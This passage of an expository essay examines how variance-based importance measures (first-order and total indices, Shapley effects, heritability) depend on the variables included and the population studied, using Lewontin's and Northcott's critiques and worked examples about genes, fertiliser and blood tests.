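The lower limit rises to the true share because, for any given rainfall, an extra copy of the gene adds the same height to every plant, so their ranks stay the same. The upper limit falls because rainfall alone predicts some of the variance, 18 percent in the settings Lei and colleagues list. They report the new upper limit as 0.75, but their formula gives about 0.82 with those settings.

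Adding a variable can change what an analyst knows about a share without changing the share itself. For the staircase lamp, a log of only the downstairs switch is consistent with any share from 0 to 1. Recording the upstairs switch as well narrows the range to 1. These two results are compatible, whereas an analyst who assumed comonotonicity would have reported a share of 0 from the first log and 1 after adding the upstairs switch.

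Lei and colleagues regard the remaining range as a real limit on what anyone can know about nature and nurture, because nobody can establish how strongly genes interact with unobserved environmental factors.

Combining several experiments can sometimes replace the assumption about ranks. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) combines trials on different populations, assuming that the chance of each outcome with treatment, given a person's outcome without it, is the same in every trial. Suppose 20 percent of patients in one trial recover without a drug and 42 percent recover with it, while in another trial the figures are 60 and 66 percent. Both trials fit the assumption only if 30 percent of the patients who would stay ill without the drug recover with it, and 90 percent of those who would recover without it also recover with it. In the first trial, 2 percent of patients would therefore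 recover only without the drug, which comonotonicity rules out.

The problem disappears when the whole causal system, not just its last step, is a program. Gao and Zhao suggest applying their measure to generative models, which use random draws to produce data such as text or images. If the analyst can rerun the model with one draw changed and all the others kept the same, they can observe the unit's other outcome.

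## Whether dependence on the included variables is a defect

The complaint against shares that change with the included set can be set out as an argument:

- A variable's share describes the relation between that variable and the output.
- Recording another variable does not change that relation.
- So recording another variable should not change the share.

The argument that a variable's index should depend only on "the relation between a variable and the output" works for only some meanings of that phrase. It seems obvious for the staircase lamp, because the downstairs switch works the lamp in the same way whether or not anyone records the position of the upstairs switch. It therefore seems wrong that recording that position raises the downstairs switch's total index from 0 to 1.

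### When the share ought to change

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and wants to know how they relate to a disease. The doctor might ask whether one biomarker is associated with the disease, whether it improves the best possible prediction when all the others are available, or whether some particular set of the others could replace it. The doctor cannot answer more than one of these questions with a single score.

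To adapt one of their examples, suppose an accurate blood test measures the severity of a disease exactly. A cheaper test gives the same figure plus an independent error, whose variance is a tenth of the variance in severity. The cheap test alone predicts 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, of the variance in severity. A clinic with no test gains that much by buying it, while a clinic that already has the accurate test gains nothing. The cheap test's total index equals the first gain when the analysis leaves out the accurate test, and the second when the analysis includes it. A measure that gave the cheap test the same share in both clinics would misstate the gain for at least one of them.

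How much a variable adds to a prediction depends on the variable, the output and what the person making the prediction already knows. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) writes the importance of some variables J, for someone who already knows the variables C, as AI(X_J | X_C). The importance of the cheap test is therefore 0.91 given nothing and 0 given the accurate test. These are different quantities, and both values held before either clinic bought anything. Confusion arises only when someone reports one of them without saying which variables were already known.

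This is the reading of the three-coin example that Gao and Zhao accept as legitimate. It supports the total index better than it supports the Shapley effect. With all three coins in the analysis, W₁ has a Shapley effect of 1/6, but learning W₁ either determines the output or adds nothing, so nobody gains 1/6 by learning it. The 1/6 is an average over the orders in which someone could learn the coins, and most of those orders may not match anyone's actual situation. The Shapley effect makes more sense as a way to divide credit among the variables on a list. Read that way, it unsurprisingly changes with the list, just as a diner's share of a restaurant bill changes when someone else agrees to pay part of it.

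A question can also depend on another variable without depending on the whole list. *Null importance* treats definitions of fairness as different ways for a protected attribute, such as race, to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of the attribute. Equalised odds requires this among people who have the same true outcome. If a lender adds a column to its files without changing the predictions, the model still meets or fails each definition as before because, unlike the total index, neither definition depends on the full set of other variables in the file.

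### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that many disputes about importance measures come from mixing up two aims. Auditors want to know how a model behaves, including on inputs that never occur in practice, while scientists want to use the model to learn about the phenomenon it represents.

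In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a program predicts an outcome by subtracting one column of data from another. The columns are identical and unrelated to the outcome, so the program always predicts 0, and its average squared error is 1. Shuffling one column raises the error to 3, so permutation importance, which measures this rise, gives that column a score of 2. The score is useful to an auditor, because the program's predictions will get worse if the columns ever stop matching. But a scientist would be mistaken to take it as evidence that the column is associated with the outcome.

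The auditor can fully accept that dependence on the included variables is a defect. A program's formula stays the same when someone adds an unused column to the data, so a measure of how the formula uses its inputs should stay the same too. The measure does stay the same if the analyst redraws each input independently of the others, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend.

Whether this dependence is a defect for a scientist depends on how the research question is phrased. In Freiesleben and colleagues' running example, a researcher wants to know how pupils' maths grades relate to their Portuguese grades. A linear model that uses only the Portuguese grade has a mean squared error of 16.0. A neural network that uses all the available attributes, such as age and parents' education, reduces this to 8.9. To answer the original question with the network, the researcher averages its predictions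 over pupils who have the same Portuguese grade. If the network were the best possible predictor, this average would equal the expected maths grade given the Portuguese grade, regardless of which other attributes the network used.

The first-order index of the Portuguese grade is the variance of the average maths grade at each Portuguese grade, divided by the variance of maths grades. It stays the same when other attributes are added or removed because the researcher decided which variables the question was about before choosing which ones to put in the model. If the researcher had asked how much the Portuguese grade adds to what all the other attributes explain, the answer would have depended on which attributes the school recorded.

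Neither version shows whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's maths. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that researchers can learn only about associations from such methods unless they make further assumptions. According to the description of the software package *xplainfi* (2026), a feature's importance does not imply that it has a causal effect.

Gao and Zhao give an example in which the associative and causal questions have different answers. A computer model forecasts the weather, and a television presenter reads the forecast out. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on either, and learns nothing more from the second after hearing the first. But a broadcaster that wants better forecasts has to improve the computer model, because a new presenter would read out the same forecast. This is true whichever of the two an analyst records.

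The measures discussed so far answer different questions:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How well does this variable predict the output by itself? | First-order index |
| How much worse would prediction be without it, if we kept the rest? | Total index |
| How should the variables on this list divide the credit? | Shapley effect |
| How does the program's formula respond to this input? | Total index with each input redrawn independently |
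| How much would the output change if we redrew the variable's own noise? | Counterfactual explainability |

The complaint is justified when an analyst estimates a total index or Shapley effect from recorded data and presents it as describing the formula or causes, but not when someone uses the same number to decide which blood test to buy.

### Lewontin's objection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made an older and broader criticism during a dispute about intelligence: shares of variance don't measure causes at all, however carefully the analyst chooses the variables. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued in 1969 that because IQ scores are highly heritable, differences in environment could not account for the gap between the average scores of black and white Americans. Lewontin replied in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that heritability does not measure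 how much a change in the environment could achieve. A trait with a heritability of 1 in a population can still respond completely to a new treatment. Otherwise nobody could treat inherited metabolic disorders.

Lewontin compares two pairs of builders. If both men in a pair lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Genes and environment are like the second pair, so it makes no sense to say how many inches of a person's height came from each. Statisticians avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in height comes from each, but Lewontin argues that this is a different question. Its answer depends on which genes and environments a particular population has, and a small genetic share could mean either that the genes have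 little effect or that everyone has the same ones.

Suppose the yield of a field is Y = A + B, where A is the contribution of fertiliser, B is the contribution of rain, and the two are independent. If both have a variance of 1, the yield has a variance of 2 and A's share of that variance is 1/2. In a region with more erratic rainfall, B might have a variance of 9. The yield then has a variance of 10 and A's share is 1/10, although the fertiliser adds as much to each field's yield as before. If all the farmers used the same amount of fertiliser, its share would be 0.

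A's share differs between the two regions whichever measure is used. A and B are independent and don't interact, so the first-order index, the total index and the Shapley effect all give A a share of 1/2 in one region and 1/10 in the other, whether or not B is included as an explanatory variable.

A causal graph doesn't help either. The graph is the same in both regions, and half the average squared change in yield from redrawing A is 1 in both. The counterfactual share divides this by the variance of the yield, so it is again 1/2 in one region and 1/10 in the other.

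One could report the 1 without dividing it by Var(Y). That works for fertiliser and rain because their effects add up. Lewontin allows this exception because the difference a gene makes is then the same in every environment. With an interaction, the undivided figure changes too. Suppose Y = A + B + AB, where A and B have mean 0 and A has variance 1. A's part of the variance is then 2 when B has variance 1, and 10 when B has variance 9, according to the formula that Lei and colleagues give for such models. A's share falls from 2/3 to about 0.53, even though redrawing A changes the output much more.

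Lewontin also describes a causal chain in which genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. In an analysis of variance, economic success would appear heritable. Counterfactual explainability would also attribute variation in income to the genes, since a twin with different genes would have had a different income. The genes are a cause in this example, but readers can't tell from the number alone that they act through the employers. The graph shows this if the analyst has drawn that path.

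Lewontin concluded that geneticists should "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". He recommended using the norm of reaction instead, a table or curve that gives the trait for each combination of genes and environment. For the crop, this would be the formula A + B, which is the same in both regions.

### The farmer's decision

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, extends the criticism with the example of a different farm. Three fertilisers give average plant heights of 80, 50 and 20, and three breeds give 55, 50 and 45. All nine combinations are equally common, and fertiliser and breed do not interact. Fertiliser accounts for 97 percent of the variance, so it seems the obvious thing to spend money on.

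But the farmer has to choose between particular improvements. Suppose the budget would cover either the best breed for every plant, or the best fertiliser for 40 percent of the plants instead of a third, with the other two fertilisers split equally among the rest. The breed would raise the average height by 5 and the fertiliser by 3. If the same money bought the best fertiliser for half the plants, the fertiliser would raise the average by 7.5 and be the better choice. The 97 percent is the same in both situations.

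Northcott therefore defines the strength of a cause as a difference between two outcomes:

E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W),

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative, and W stands for the background conditions, which stay the same. This gives the farmer the right advice. It is also openly relative, because the result depends on the alternative and on the background. If even a good measure of causal strength depends on context, then dependence on context can't be a defect in itself.

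However, the background conditions in this definition are facts about the farm. Poor soil can limit what a fertiliser achieves whether or not the farmer has had the soil tested. But the total index of the downstairs switch depends on which variables the analyst includes. Someone can accept that causes are relative to background conditions without accepting that they are also relative to the analyst's choice of variables.

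Northcott also accepts that variance is sometimes the right thing to study. A buyer who wants plants of uniform height cares about what makes heights vary, so the 97 percent is relevant to that buyer.

### What a share of variance can still tell us about causes

*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) works out what heritability implies for such a buyer's problem. In its first example, two equally common genotypes of a plant grow at three temperatures. One reaches heights of 5, 10 and 15, and the other 15, 20 and 25. Genes account for 60 percent of the variance. If a grower replaced all the plants with a single genotype, the variance would fall by exactly 60 percent, so the share correctly predicts the effect of this intervention.

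In the second example, the other genotype reaches 27, 20 and 13 instead, so it does worse as the first does better. Heritability is now about 50 percent. Growing only the first genotype would cut the variance by 66 percent, and growing only the second would cut it by 34 percent. Heritability equals the average of these two reductions, but neither choice would reduce the variance by that amount.

A first-order index averages over the values at which a variable could be fixed, so it can be 0 even when fixing the variable at any of them changes the variance. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins that take the values −1 and +1, and Y = B + AB. A's first-order index is 0, yet fixing A at −1 removes all the variance, while fixing it at +1 doubles the variance from 2 to 4. Lewontin had warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation.

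These examples support a narrower conclusion than Lewontin's. When the variables are independent, a share of variance carries causal information, but only about the effect of removing the differences that exist in one population. If the variables also interact, the share is only an average over the different ways of removing those differences.

In *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, Bourrat (2019) defends this kind of local claim using the philosopher Kenneth Waters's distinction between potential and actual difference makers. A potential difference maker would change the outcome if it varied, while an actual one does vary in the population, and its variation changes the outcome. Suppose three genotypes carry the same risk of skin cancer and a fourth carries a higher risk. In a population with only the first three, genes are not an actual difference maker and heritability is 0.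 In a population where the fourth replaces one of them, heritability is positive, even though the biology of skin cancer is the same in both populations.

Bourrat argues that this kind of dependence is common outside genetics. The effect of sunlight on skin cancer may also depend on how much exposure varies, and on people's diet and use of sunscreen. Anyone who refuses to call heritability causal because it is local would have to reject many accepted causal claims in other sciences. This is a good reply to the charge that shares of variance have nothing to do with causes, but it doesn't justify using a figure from one population to infer what would happen under different conditions, which is what Lewontin was attacking.

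### Whether a share should depend on the population

Lei and colleagues go further and call the dependence on the population a feature of their definition, because heritability is a concept from population genetics. The income study gives this view some support. Gao and Zhao compared age groups and years to see whether the shares differed, and a measure that did not depend on the population could not have shown any difference. But this dependence also makes the fall in the share for sex as hard to interpret as the fall in the share for fertiliser, which came entirely from the rain.

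The complaint's starting point needs a correction even for causal measures, because a share describes the relation between a variable and the output in a particular population and can change when the population does. Dependence on the population still differs from dependence on the included variables, since rainfall is more erratic in one region than another whether or not anyone measures it.

The difference is less sharp in practice, because analysts also choose the population. Let Y = A + B again, with A and B as independent fair coins. A's counterfactual share is 1/2, and adding B to the graph leaves it at 1/2. But if the analyst splits the cases by B and analyses each group separately, B is constant within each group, so A's share is 1 in both. Gao and Zhao did something similar when they divided people by age. If they had put age in the causal graph instead, the shares for sex, race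 and education would have been fractions of the variance in income across all ages, and could have been quite different.
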